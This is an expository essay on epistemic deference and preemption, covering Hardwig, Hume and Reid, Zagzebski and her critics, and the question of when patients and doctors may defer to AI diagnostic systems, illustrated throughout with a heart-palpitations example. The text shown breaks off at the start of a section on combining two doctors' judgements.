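# Deference to accepted authorities: when trust in a source can substitute for checking its claims

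## Believing a claim because a source says so

Epistemic deference means believing a claim because a source reports it, without working through the reasons for it. People defer to doctors, newspapers, textbooks and thermometers, and lately to AI systems. They get most of their beliefs about the world beyond their immediate surroundings this way. Social epistemologists, the philosophers who study how people get knowledge from one another, ask when deference is reasonable. The question is hardest when the person deferring could not check the claim even if they wanted to.

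A patient's heart seems to skip beats. A cardiologist reads the patient's electrocardiogram and says that these are premature ventricular contractions, extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and that in this case they are harmless. The patient, who cannot read an electrocardiogram, stops worrying.

The cardiologist is a *source* for the patient, just as the machine that drew the tracing was a source for the cardiologist. The patient has received *testimony*, a claim that came from someone else rather than from the patient's own observation or reasoning. The patient *defers* by believing the claim because the cardiologist said it. In doing so, the patient treats the cardiologist as an *epistemic authority*, a source they take to be better placed than they are to get the truth about their heart. They can be mistaken about this, since a fluent quack can also be an authority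 for someone. *Verification* would be a check of the claim itself that does not depend on the cardiologist's word, such as a second reading of the tracing by someone who has not heard the first verdict. Looking at the cardiologist's diploma is not verification, because a diploma is not evidence about the patient's heart. *Certification* is a declaration that a claim meets some stated standard, made so that others can skip the check. The cardiologist certifies the finding by signing a report so that the family doctor can rely on it without repeating the test.

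*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* points out that one can rely on genuine experts without believing them on their authority. For example, if a cardiologist shows a patient the ECG and teaches them to spot the early, wide beats, the patient is using the expert's help but no longer taking that part of the diagnosis on the expert's word.

### What "certified" can mean

"The cardiologist has confirmed it" might mean any of the following:

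1. The claim is true.
2. Someone who believes the claim is justified in believing it.
3. One may act on the claim without checking it.
4. One may pass the claim on as established.

A doctor's signature on a diagnosis can help justify a patient's belief in it, but the belief may still be false. A careful cardiologist with a clean tracing will occasionally miss a rare disease, and the patient who believed the diagnosis did nothing wrong. A patient may also be foolish to believe a quack whose guess happens to be true.

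Whether to act depends on the stakes as much as on the evidence. The cardiologist's word is enough for a patient to stop worrying about the odd flutter. Before a surgeon burns away a patch of heart muscle to treat a severe case, the patient would want more, since a second reading of the tracing takes little effort. People also sometimes act well on claims nobody has established, as when emergency doctors who suspect bacterial meningitis give antibiotics before the lab results arrive.

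A claim should need the most support when someone passes it on. The patient who tells the next doctor "I have harmless extra beats" leaves out the date, the tracing and any hedges the cardiologist attached. If the next doctor writes that down, the file will contain two entries that look like separate findings but rest on the same one. People who read the file later will skip a check because of evidence they cannot see.

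### Why experts defer too

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that specialists are in much the same position as the patient, a layperson who believes a claim without having the evidence for it.

Suppose person A has good reasons, meaning evidence, to believe some proposition *p*, and person B has no such evidence but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. Hardwig argues that B then has good reasons to believe *p*, even if B has not investigated *p*, could not become competent to do so, cannot assess A's evidence and might not understand it if A explained it. Requiring personal evidence seems worse. The more a culture knows, the smaller the share that any one member can check, so this requirement would make people less rational as their culture learned more.

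In the paper's weakest step, Hardwig adds that B's reasons are evidence about A, not evidence for *p*. He argues that the case for *p* gets no stronger when B learns that A has made it.

If cardiologists are usually right about tracings, a cardiologist's verdict makes the diagnosis more probable, so it is evidence in the ordinary sense. Hardwig anticipated this objection and retreated, in a footnote, to the weaker claim that B's reasons (the patient's) depend logically on A's (the cardiologist's). That is enough to show that a thousand patients who believe the cardiologist add nothing to the cardiologist's reasons for the diagnosis.

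B can of course ask around about A. But asking other physicians which cardiologist is good only lengthens the chain: B now relies on C's judgement of A as well as on A's judgement of the tracing. Hardwig's conclusion is severe. Laypeople may raise objections, but they must let the expert judge whether the objections are any good, and sometimes it is irrational to think for oneself. (Whether the expert's verdict should also replace the layperson's own reasons, a view known as preemption, is a further dispute.)

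The main example is a particle physics article with 99 authors, published in 1983 by a team working at the Stanford Linear Accelerator. It reported how often a beam of photons produces charmed particles. William Bugg, one of the 99, told Hardwig how the work was done. Making the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places divided up the analysis. They looked through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that showed charm. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could carry out the theoretical revisions the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither the experimentalists nor the theorists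 could have built the machine.

Hardwig concedes that this is an extreme case, but only five of the 42 articles on particles and fields that the same journal published over three months of that year had a single author. Researchers also appeal to authority, on a smaller scale, when they cite a result in an ordinary footnote and use it as a premise. Hardwig observes that scientists do not repeat one another's experiments unless the experiment is important and something about it seems fishy.

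Hardwig offers two answers to the question of who knows the result, and leaves the reader to choose between them. Each physicist may know it vicariously, without having the evidence or even fully understanding the result. Or only the community may know it, and no individual member does. If the second answer is right, "we know this" can be true even when none of the people present could defend the claim.

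### Hume, Reid and the alert hearer

Hardwig's formula requires B to have good reasons for thinking well of A, but it doesn't specify how good those reasons must be or where they come from. Philosophers have argued about both questions since the eighteenth century. Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that reductionists and antireductionists mostly accept that people gain knowledge from what others tell them. They disagree about how and when this happens.

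David Hume wrote that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony, which he treated as reasoning from experience. On his account, we count the past occasions on which reports matched the facts and those on which they did not, and subtract the smaller number from the greater. A hundred observations against fifty leave a doubtful expectation, while a hundred against one give a fairly strong assurance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, the modern descendant of this view, reductionism, holds that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker if and only if two conditions are met. The hearer must have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons must not themselves rest ultimately on testimony. The hearer must also have no undefeated defeater,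 that is, no standing reason to think the testimony false or probably false.

The clause about reasons that do not rest on testimony is very demanding. The patient probably knows little about cardiologists that nobody told them, since the diploma, the hospital's success rates and the family doctor's recommendation are all testimony. On a strict reading, Hardwig's chain of experts vouching for experts fails the test however long it gets, and so does nearly everyone's belief about their own date of birth.

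Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, held that people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to, much as they believe their eyes without first proving that their eyes work. One of his arguments was that if belief in testimony grew out of experience, children would believe the least, when in fact they believe the most. This entitlement covers what people are told about their date of birth, but it also covers what they read on an anonymous website, at least until they notice a warning sign, which is unlikely if they never look for one.

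This leads to a middle position, on which the hearer needs no track record but has to stay alert. Elizabeth Fricker, who comes from Hume's side of the dispute, argued in *Against Gullibility* (1994) that hearers should monitor speakers for signs of insincerity or incompetence. *Caveat usor: Trust and Epistemic Vigilance towards AI* (2023) argues that trust should always come with some vigilance, because trusting is always risky and any judgement that someone is trustworthy can turn out wrong.

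Sensible patients are alert in much this way, but alertness has a limit. A patient can notice that a cardiologist barely glanced at the tracing, or sells the supplement he recommends, but not that he misread the tracing in good faith. Alertness is far better for detecting dishonesty and carelessness than honest error. It also depends on a lifetime's practice at reading other people, much of which is useless with a language model because its wrong answers can come in the same even prose as its right ones.

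### Trusting and relying

Philosophers usually distinguish trust from mere reliance by how people react when what they counted on fails to happen. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* retells the case Annette Baier used to draw this distinction. A colleague walks past a teacher's door at five to twelve every day, and the teacher starts using this as a signal to leave for class. If the colleague doesn't appear one day, the teacher may be disappointed but has no complaint. If the colleague had promised to knock, the teacher would feel betrayed. Baier concluded that we can rely on objects but trust only people. Most later accounts kept that restriction but disagreed about whether the truster expects goodwill, responsiveness to being counted on, or the keeping of a commitment.

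Nguyen drops the restriction and defines trusting an information source on some subject as having "an attitude of not questioning" what it delivers on that subject. This attitude combines a disposition to accept what the source delivers with a second disposition to deflect questions about the first. Strong enough reasons can still lead someone to question the source, and trust comes in degrees. Climbers trust a rope in this sense when they don't think about its reliability, which leaves them free to think about the climb. Patients trust a doctor when they act on the advice without stopping to consider the doctor's credentials or motives.

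Nguyen's best evidence is a car accident in which another driver swerved across a country road and hit Nguyen head-on. Afterwards Nguyen relied on other drivers just as much as before and would have rated their goodwill the same, but could no longer stop thinking about them.

So a patient can defer to a doctor without trusting them, by taking the prescribed tablets but looking up each one. It also follows that trust, in this sense, is not evidence that the source is reliable. Nguyen separates what trust is from a person's grounds for it, and a toddler who eats whatever a parent hands over trusts the parent without any grounds.

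*Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes "paradigmatic trust", which tries to combine an unquestioning attitude with the vigilance that the middle position demands. A person with this kind of trust stops assessing a source only after experience has borne out earlier, deliberate assessments of it. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention as long as the source stays the same. But a source can change after the assessments stop, just as a rope ages after a climber stops inspecting it.

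### When an appeal to authority is a fallacy

In an argument from authority, someone concludes that a claim should be believed because an expert on the subject asserts it. This can be a good argument that the claim is probably true, depending on the details of the case. Hardly anyone who quotes a doctor is attempting a deduction, which would fail because experts make mistakes. Logic textbooks nevertheless often list the argument among the fallacies, under John Locke's name for it, *argumentum ad verecundiam*.

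Deference goes wrong most plainly when the expert's training is in another field, as when a physicist gives advice on diet. It also goes wrong when someone quotes one expert from a divided profession. Hardwig grants that a layperson has no method for settling real disagreement among the best experts, and must either suspend belief or admit to believing on grounds that are not rational. There may also be reasons to doubt a particular expert, such as a stake in the outcome, a refusal to admit a mistake, or a habit of covering for colleagues. Attacking the speaker is normally a fallacy, but Hardwig observes that such attacks carry more weight from a layperson than from a peer. Peers can test a biased colleague's arguments on their merits, but a layperson has only the expert's word, so reasons to distrust the expert are also reasons to doubt the claim.

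An appeal to authority also adds little when the audience can see the evidence and knows how to read it. If two cardiologists disagree over a tracing they can both see, "I am the senior consultant" adds very little. Carl Sagan's advice to mistrust arguments from authority suits that situation better than it suits the 99 physicists, most of whom could not have re-derived most of their own paper. Rejecting an argument because the person who made it lacks a title is just as bad as accepting one because the person has a title.

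### Expert or instrument

If the patient's diagnosis comes from an AI system, the patient may trust it as an expert or as an instrument, and the grounds for trust differ. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a clinician's authority rests on training, experience and a body of knowledge, while trust in a machine depends on its design, its calibration and the user's confidence that it works. The paper notes that people still grant authority to calculators, and now to generative AI for jobs such as summarising patient consultations and assessing job applications.

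Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that the AI systems scientists use share features with both instruments and experts, and that whatever entitles scientists to rely on them is philosophically new. According to one popular argument, a patient can't see inside a cardiologist's head any more than inside a neural network, so the patient may trust the network as much as the cardiologist. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, attacks this analogy, particularly the step from "both are somewhat opaque" to "both are black boxes that deserve the same blind trust". Boisseau is also wary of the vocabulary. The abstract of a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, refers to systems "unscrupulously presented" as capable of making decisions or issuing diagnoses.

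Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show that an AI system can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They find Boisseau's objections unsuccessful and suggest that AI is a new kind of case, in which being a scientific instrument need not rule out being an expert.

The two positions are less opposed than they look in the exchange. An AI system could be a legitimate authority without deserving blind trust, and Hardwig's layperson does not trust blindly either, since B needs good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. *Experts or Authorities* (2024) argues that AI systems lack genuine expertise because expertise requires understanding, but someone could fully accept this and still ask whether to believe the output. Most definitions of testimony also require a speaker who intends to communicate,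 which present AI systems probably do not. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) therefore proposes to model them as if they were human testifiers, use the model where the resemblance holds, and keep track of where it fails.

The comparison between trusting a human expert and trusting an AI system fails most clearly on accountability. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, reports a widely held view that collaborative science requires trust, not just reliance, and that trust can exist only between agents who can answer for what they do. If that is right, this account of collaborative science does not cover research that depends on an opaque AI system. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) makes the same point against anyone who replies, following Hardwig, that dependence is normal. The physicists in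 Hardwig's example depended on colleagues with reputations to lose, whereas an AI system stakes no reputation on its claims and nobody can sanction it as they would a member of the profession, though they can hold its developers to account.

One answer is to treat the system as an instrument and trust the people who tested it. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, earned its reputation largely through a blind competition, whose organisers scored its predictions against structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. Biologists can rely on it without trusting it as they would a colleague. This works well for a system with one job and a known right answer to compare against. It is much harder for a chatbot that will answer anything, because a good score on last year's questions may be weak evidence that it will answer a patient's new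 question correctly.

Accountability is one of the four things that "certified" can mean. Of the four, it matters least to whether a claim is true and most to whether the claim can be passed on. A well-tested system that can't be held accountable may still be right more often than the cardiologist, and a patient with good evidence of that may be justified in believing its diagnosis. But when a diagnosis enters the medical record as established, the next doctor needs someone to call and question, and for now that is the clinician who signs the report.

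## Whether an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons

Suppose the patient with the extra heartbeats had views about them before the appointment. The flutter goes away when they climb stairs, which they took for a good sign, but an uncle died suddenly at fifty, which they took for a bad one. Then the cardiologist tells them that the beats are harmless. On the total evidence view, the patient should treat the verdict as one more piece of evidence, much heavier than the stairs and the uncle, and weigh everything together. Under preemption, the patient would stop relying on the stairs and the uncle, and believe that the beats are harmless solely because the cardiologist believes it.

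A patient who weighs the cardiologist's verdict together with their own reasons will usually reach the same belief as one who preempts, letting the verdict replace those reasons. The patient who preempts never disagrees with the cardiologist. The patient who weighs everything does so only when their own reasons are strong enough to change the conclusion.

### From commands to beliefs

Linda Zagzebski made the best-known case for preemption in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), which adapts the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of political authority. Raz thought that legitimate authorities provide a service, because people often act better on the reasons they already have by following a directive than by working out each case themselves. McMyler (2014) explains in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* that such a directive is supposed to both reflect and replace those reasons.

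Zagzebski applies four of Raz's theses to belief. Content-independence means that the patient's reason for believing the cardiologist does not depend on what the cardiologist concludes. As Baril notes in a review of *Epistemic Authority*, if the authority had believed something else, the follower would have had reason to believe that instead. According to the preemption thesis, the cardiologist's belief replaces the patient's other reasons rather than adding to them. The patient need not forget about the uncle, but the uncle no longer counts as a reason for or against the belief.

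The dependency thesis concerns how the authority arrives at a view. Raz says authorities should act on the reasons that apply to their subjects. Zagzebski describes an epistemic authority as someone who does what followers would do if they were more conscientious or better at getting the truth, so a fortune-teller who is right only by luck presumably doesn't qualify.

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, gives two versions of the justification thesis, which is the test for who counts as an authority. In the first, I should treat someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by trying to figure it out myself. In the second, I should do so if I judge that the belief I get from them is more likely to survive my own conscientious reflection. She also applies the second version to communities,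 since one aim of the book is to show that belief on the authority of institutions such as the Catholic Church can be justified.

Zagzebski wants to persuade people who prize thinking for themselves, so she starts from self-trust. You can't check your senses and memory without using them, so you have to place some trust in your own faculties. Other people have faculties much like yours, so consistency commits you to some trust in theirs, and some of those people are better placed than you are. Baril doubts the step from trusting yourself to trusting others, because Zagzebski's reason for self-trust is that you would otherwise suffer inner conflict, and this reason may not extend to other people. Being offered a cupcake for trusting yourself would give you no reason to trust Joe, however similar his faculties were to yours.

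Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, adds that Zagzebski's appeal to self-trust would not establish preemption anyway. Self-trust gives me a defeasible reason to believe what another person believes. If I trust that person more than myself, I should apparently give their belief more weight, but it doesn't follow that their belief should replace my other reasons. Zagzebski uses an argument of Raz's to support that further step.

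### The track-record argument

Raz imagines someone deciding whether to sell some shares. A financial expert gives advice, and all the client knows about the expert is that the expert is more likely to make the right decision. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The expert gets more of these decisions right than the client does.
2. The client knows nothing that would reveal which of the expert's recommendations are the bad ones.
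3. Giving some weight to the client's own judgment makes a difference only if it sometimes leads the client to override the expert.
4. When the client overrides the expert, the client is more likely to be wrong than the expert.
5. So any policy of sometimes overriding the expert produces more mistakes than always following the expert.

An example shows why step 4 follows. Suppose the expert gets 90 decisions out of 100 right, the client gets 70 right, and they disagree about 30. Each decision has only two options, so whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. To produce those totals, the expert must be right in 25 of the disagreements and the client in 5. If the client overrides the expert in six disagreements picked at random, the client will on average lose five right decisions and gain one.

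The argument works for the case Raz describes, provided that wrongly selling costs about as much as wrongly holding on. But it needs premise 2, and people often know more than Raz's client. A client who has just walked past the company's boarded-up factory has a reason to think this particular recommendation is bad. The track-record argument gives that client no reason to keep quiet about the factory, because it assumes the client has no such information.

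### Authority over action and authority over belief

Keren accepts preemption but thinks this argument fails to support it, because belief differs from action. The client must either sell or not sell, since putting off the decision amounts to not selling. Someone wondering whether a claim is true can believe it, disbelieve it, or suspend judgment.

If the 100 questions in the tally had been about what to believe, a layperson who always followed the expert would end up with 90 true beliefs and 10 false ones. One who suspended judgment whenever the two disagreed would end up with 65 true beliefs and 5 false ones. Suspending judgment halves the number of errors but loses 25 true beliefs. The better policy depends on how much worse it is to be wrong than to have no opinion, so always following the expert is no longer best for everyone.

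Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgment too, so the follower should believe or withhold as the authority says. She also grants that someone who hates falsehood more than they love truth could reasonably withhold more often. Her reply only partly answers Keren. An expert deciding whether to withhold usually doesn't know that this particular layperson disagrees, and the disagreement is informative because, in the tally, the expert is right about 93% of the time when the two agree and about 83% of the time when they don't. The reply works much better for a patient guessing at an electrocardiogram. The patient's guesses have nothing to do with the facts, so a disagreement is no evidence that the cardiologist has made a mistake.

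Keren's next difference is that doing one's best can be enough to justify an action but not a belief. Suppose Al knows that he would very probably get some question wrong, and that Sue, a sophomore, is also very likely to get it wrong, but slightly less likely than he is. Following Sue is Al's best way of forming a belief, but he still isn't justified in believing what she says. Zagzebski noticed that an authority might be better than the follower without being very good, but Keren complains that she never says what else a justified follower needs. He suggests that the follower must be justified in thinking that the authority has good reasons for the belief.

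This requirement is close to Hardwig's, and it rests on another contrast with political authority. Epistemic authorities pass good reasons on to other people but can't create them by decree, whereas a law that everyone must drive on the left creates a reason to do so. A cardiologist's opinion can't make a heartbeat harmless. If the cardiologist has no good reasons for that opinion, Keren says, the patient's reason for believing it is merely misleading.

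McMyler doubts that Raz's idea can be applied to belief. For Raz, a preemptive reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, and choosing which reasons to act on is itself a kind of action. McMyler finds no equivalent for belief, because "should I believe this for that reason?" isn't a question about whether something is true. Trent Dougherty doubts that people are capable of preempting their reasons, and Zagzebski agrees that the psychology needs a close look. A patient who has been told not to count the uncle, for example, will probably go on thinking about him.

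Keren's positive argument for preemption is about trust. You don't trust the babysitter if you install cameras throughout the house just in case, and you don't trust a speaker if you go back over all the evidence as a precaution. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, answers that trust comes in degrees, and that a listener can take fewer precautions without giving them all up. Keren has also shown only that complete trust involves preemption, not that complete trust is rational. Jäger's argument seems stronger to me, although Keren is surely right that at some point checking up on a person becomes incompatible with trusting them.

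### Reasons the authority may lack

As a trainee pilot, the philosopher Joseph Bocheński had to plan a long flight. After careful calculations, he decided to pass point A at 9,500 feet and go on to point B. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, said that 5,500 feet was enough and that he should fly via C and D, and took off without explaining why. Bocheński followed. Jäger retells the story to show that an authority may not have considered a novice's reasons, which may be good ones. The trainee could not tell whether the instructor had rejected his calculations or never considered them.

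Katherine Dormandy raises a further objection for cases where the layperson already agrees with the authority. She argues that preemption makes people drop good support for their beliefs. Let *a* be the fact that the cardiologist believes the beats are harmless, and let *r* be the patient's observation that the beats stop on the stairs. In Jäger's notation, Dormandy claims that Pr(*p* | *a* and *r*) > Pr(*p* | *a*), so the diagnosis is more probable given both reasons than given the cardiologist's belief alone. A patient who discards *r* is therefore less confident than they are entitled to be, and has no support for the belief if the cardiologist turns out to be an impostor.

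Preemptionists object that this counts *r* twice. If the patient mentioned the stairs and the cardiologist took them into account, the verdict already reflects *r*. Jäger replies that "the cardiologist believes it partly because of *r*" is a different reason from *r* itself, so the two can be added together. This doesn't seem enough to me, because a newspaper story and another paper's reprint of it are also different documents, yet the reprint adds almost nothing. *r* adds support only if it still changes the probability once the patient knows the verdict. If the cardiologist knew about the stairs and gave them the right weight, the probability stays the same and Dormandy's inequality becomes an equality. *r* does change the probability if the cardiologist never heard about the stairs. Dormandy's objection is therefore strongest in Bocheński's kind of case.

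### Preemption within limits

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend a narrower form of preemption that takes account of this. In *Epistemic Authority*, they treat the authority's belief as an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to think that a piece of evidence doesn't support what it seemed to support. For example, learning that a red lamp is shining on a wall undercuts the visual evidence that the wall is red, without showing that it is any other colour. Similarly, the cardiologist's verdict gives the patient reason to think that someone has already evaluated the patient's evidence, and done it better. The patient should then stop relying on their own reading of that evidence. There is nothing unusual about doing this, since people discount undercut evidence all the time.

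In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel sets out a version with two limits. The authority's verdict replaces the layperson's own evidence only if that evidence belongs to the authority's field and the layperson has no reason to think the authority ignored it. If the patient forgot to mention the uncle and the cardiologist never asked about the family, the uncle still counts as evidence, and the patient should mention him.

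Within these limits, Hexsel reconstructs the argument in terms of credences, or degrees of belief. If the layperson gives their own evidence *E* some weight of its own, their credence will differ at least slightly from the authority's. But they have reason to think that the authority collects and evaluates such evidence better, and therefore that the authority's credence is more accurate. It would be irrational to hold the less accurate credence, so they shouldn't give *E* any weight.

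An authority can be more accurate than a layperson but less accurate than a combination of their judgments, since a strong judge and a weak one who make different mistakes can do better together than the strong one does alone. We can safely infer that the authority is more accurate than the combination only if the authority has already used *E* and weighed it properly. The two limits come close to guaranteeing that the authority has seen *E*, but not that it weighed *E* well.

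Jennifer Lackey, a persistent critic of preemption, suggests instead that people follow an authority unless they know, or are sure, that the authority is wrong. Hexsel replies that laypeople can rarely know this, and that being sure is a poor guide because laypeople are often certain of false things. Their certainty may even come from knowing too little about the subject to see its difficulties.

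Constantin and Grundmann allow laypeople to rely on their own observations. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, and the sky is clear and I can't see it, my method is at least as good as the astronomer's. They conclude that the question is no longer in the astronomer's domain. Jäger points out an odd consequence of this view, that the astronomer also loses authority over me if I see the comet exactly as predicted. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because somebody who is looking at the comet no longer needs an astronomer's word on whether it is visible, and can still trust the astronomer about its orbit.

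With these limits, Constantin and Grundmann differ little from a sensible defender of total evidence. Both would have the patient speak up about the uncle and give almost no extra weight to evidence the cardiologist has already considered. They still disagree about a layperson who suspects, without any particular reason, that the authority might have missed something. That suspicion gets no weight under limited preemption and a little under the total evidence view.

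### Following the wrong authority

Lackey's main worry is about people whose authorities are bad. Someone who grew up among white supremacists will choose authorities who share their views, and may conscientiously judge that believing them is the best route to the truth. The beliefs will also survive that person's reflection, since the community shaped the reflection too. This meets both of Zagzebski's tests, and preemption then requires the follower to set aside the doubts that might have led them to abandon those beliefs. Lackey concludes in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) that we should never believe preemptively.

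One reply is that such leaders aren't authorities at all. Jäger prefers a definition that requires an authority to actually be better placed to find the truth, and racist preachers are not. Jäger admits that this does nothing to solve the practical problem, since followers can't tell from their own perspective that they have picked the wrong people.

Grundmann gives a more useful reply. A layperson who has suspended judgment about the evidence in some field still has evidence from outside it. Other authorities may disagree, the expert may have made a plain logical mistake, or the claim may have consequences that another discipline has shown to be false. A patient whose doctor suddenly prescribes 4,000 pills a day can reasonably stop deferring without medical training. Grundmann also argues, in *Preemptive Authority* (2021), that outrageousness alone is not enough reason to reject a verdict,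 because some outrageous verdicts are true. But Jäger points out that these outside checks may be missing in a thoroughly corrupted community, where there are no dissenting experts and the doctrine may contain no logical errors.

Zagzebski herself says that a member of a church can reflect conscientiously and conclude that some teaching is no more likely to be true than the member's own view, and that someone who concludes this often will start to doubt the church's authority in general. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with full preemption, because the member could hardly reach such a conclusion without using the reasons that the church's verdict was supposed to have replaced.

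Lackey's later objection, in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), is about genuine experts. One of her cases is a gynaecologist who used his standing to sexually assault thousands of patients over 30 years. When a patient objects, he assures her that what he is doing is standard practice. Whether a procedure is standard falls within his expertise. If his verdict replaces her own evidence, she seems rationally required to believe that nothing is wrong.

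Hexsel thinks limited preemption avoids this problem. Because the doctor is lying, the patient hasn't learned what he believes, so she has no authoritative belief to defer to. Hexsel concedes that this answer may be too easy and gives a better one. The patient can reason that the doctor would call the procedure standard whether he were treating her properly or assaulting her, so his saying it is no reason by itself to think he isn't assaulting her. She needs no medical knowledge for this, only an ordinary understanding of how people behave.

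I think this answer succeeds, but it concedes more than Hexsel suggests. It works because the patient steps back from the verdict and asks what would have led the doctor to give it. If she may do this whenever she likes, an authority's verdict never permanently settles a question. A patient who has learned not to second-guess doctors is also less likely to ask. The case of the predatory expert may therefore show that preemption is bad advice for patients without refuting it as a theory of rational belief.

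### What deference does to understanding

When a pupil gets a geometry problem wrong, most teachers want the pupil to see where the reasoning went wrong and which parts of it were sound, not just to hear the right answer. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger calls preemption a "Hobbesian" approach to authority and contrasts it with a "Socratic" one. A Socratic authority gives people reasons to rearrange their own considerations so that each is properly placed for or against the claim. Such an authority might not know the answer. Plato's Socrates usually said he didn't, but people still understood a subject better after talking to him, or at least understood that they had been confused about it.

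The objection works against the view that preemption is all we should want from authorities, but it is weaker if preemption only settles what to believe and leaves us free to study. Raz forbade people only to act on the reasons a command displaces, not to think about them, and a pupil can similarly accept a theorem on the teacher's word while still working through the proof. But someone who has stopped using their own reasons has less cause to find out what was wrong with those reasons. How much this matters also depends on the person. The heart patient mostly wants to know whether the beats are dangerous, but a medical student who accepts every verdict the same way will make a poor cardiologist.

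Keren thinks that refusing to defer to a real authority is often irresponsible, as when laypeople reject what climate scientists tell them. Jarczewski (2025), in *Making sense of epistemic authority*, asks what positive duties people would still have towards those who know better if the preemption thesis were false, given the risk that authorities abuse their position. One plausible answer is that people must give the expert's word the weight it deserves. Someone who dismisses a whole field of science has failed in that duty whether or not the preemption thesis is true.

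### Deferring to an AI system

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks the same question about artificial epistemic authorities, AI systems that play the role of an authority for their users. Lange thinks some systems could qualify, because an authority has to be in a better position to get the truth but needn't have beliefs or intend to communicate. AI preemptionism is the view that users should let such a system's output replace their own reasons. The track-record argument makes this view attractive, especially for narrow systems that never get tired. Lange adds that AI systems operate without social or economic pressures, which is less convincing, since the companies that build them face plenty of both. Lange's paper itself mentions market pressure to release products quickly.

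Lange rejects AI preemptionism, arguing that the familiar objections grow stronger when the authority is an opaque machine. Human experts and AI systems may both overlook a layperson's reasons, but an AI system's impressive record and hidden workings encourage users to assume that it has already considered everything. A follower of a corrupt human authority can sometimes notice inconsistency or bias, whereas an AI system, according to Lange, gives no signs of hesitation or self-doubt that would warn its users. It may also shape what they read and see. A doctor who drops their own reading of a scan in favour of a human colleague's can usually reconstruct roughly how the colleague reached it, but a doctor who defers to a black-box system gives up their own reasons without getting any in return.

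The complaint about missing warning signs applies more to image classifiers than to chatbots, which hedge and explain their answers at length. But these hedges and explanations are useful only if the chatbot hedges more when it is wrong and its explanations describe what produced the answer. A user who can't check the answers will have trouble telling whether either condition holds.

Lange proposes a total evidence view in place of AI preemptionism. The user should withhold or revisit deference in any of four circumstances:

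1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In the ordinary case, when none of the four conditions holds, the user defers. Lange describes the output as a contributory reason, which the user combines with their own, but in these cases the rule gives the user's own reasons no role. In practice it's very close to Constantin and Grundmann's limited preemption, under which people also defer unless the authority is outside its field or has missed something. Lange hopes that watching for exceptions will keep doctors' skills from declining. It may help, but a doctor who defers in nearly every case won't get much practice at disagreeing.

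### Whether someone who cannot check the output can use the four conditions

Take a patient at home who gets an AI system's reading of their electrocardiogram and can't read the tracing themselves.

They can sometimes apply the first condition. If the maker sells a program for reading adults' tracings, a parent can see without knowing any cardiology that it's the wrong tool for a six-year-old. A general chatbot has no such label. The patient's question may be unusual in a way that only a cardiologist would notice, and then the patient won't know that it falls outside what the system does well.

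The second condition is nearly useless to a single patient, who sees one reading and may never learn whether it was right. Recurring errors are visible only to a body, such as a hospital or regulator, that collects many readings and compares them with what happened later. The patient can look for that body's report and believe it, but they would still be deferring, now to the people who made the comparison.

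Disagreement is much easier to spot, because a patient who shows the tracing to a second system or a doctor needs no expertise to notice that the answers differ. They do need some idea of whether the second source is comparably reliable. Agreement may reassure them too much, because two systems trained on similar data can make the same mistake. Under Lange's rule, the patient should withhold belief if the answers differ, but that doesn't settle whether to go to the hospital tonight.

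The fourth condition is easier with a crude tool than with a sophisticated one. If the program accepts only a tracing, the patient knows that its answer doesn't take the uncle into account. With a chatbot, it's often unclear what went into the answer, though the patient can do as Lange suggests and ask again with the new fact included. In both cases the patient has to realise that the fact is relevant. Someone taking a decongestant for a cold may not know that such drugs can bring on extra beats, and so won't mention it.

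The more serious difficulty is with "otherwise, the user defers". People who know little about a subject will notice few of the four warning signs, so under this rule they will defer most readily, though they are least able to tell when they shouldn't. Lange guards against this by applying the rule only to systems that have earned the status of an authority. These systems must show sustained accuracy in their domain, undergo continuing reliability checks and give users some way to detect when one of the warning signs is present. Lange concludes that few current systems would easily qualify. Narrow medical imaging systems come closest, when they have passed rigorous clinical validation and clinicians can question odd results.

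Those clinicians can look at the image themselves, which the patient at home cannot usefully do. Almost all of the patient's protection has to come from the people who tested the system beforehand and keep testing it. Under the four conditions, it is still worthwhile for the patient to mention the uncle and to get a second opinion from a source unlikely to share the first one's mistakes.

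## How far to defer, and when a check is worth its cost

Suppose a junior doctor and a cardiologist each judge whether a patient's palpitations come from a dangerous heart rhythm. Half of such patients have one. The cardiologist is right 90% of the time and the junior doctor 70%. The junior doctor has examined the patient and the cardiologist has seen only the tracing, so assume their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely.

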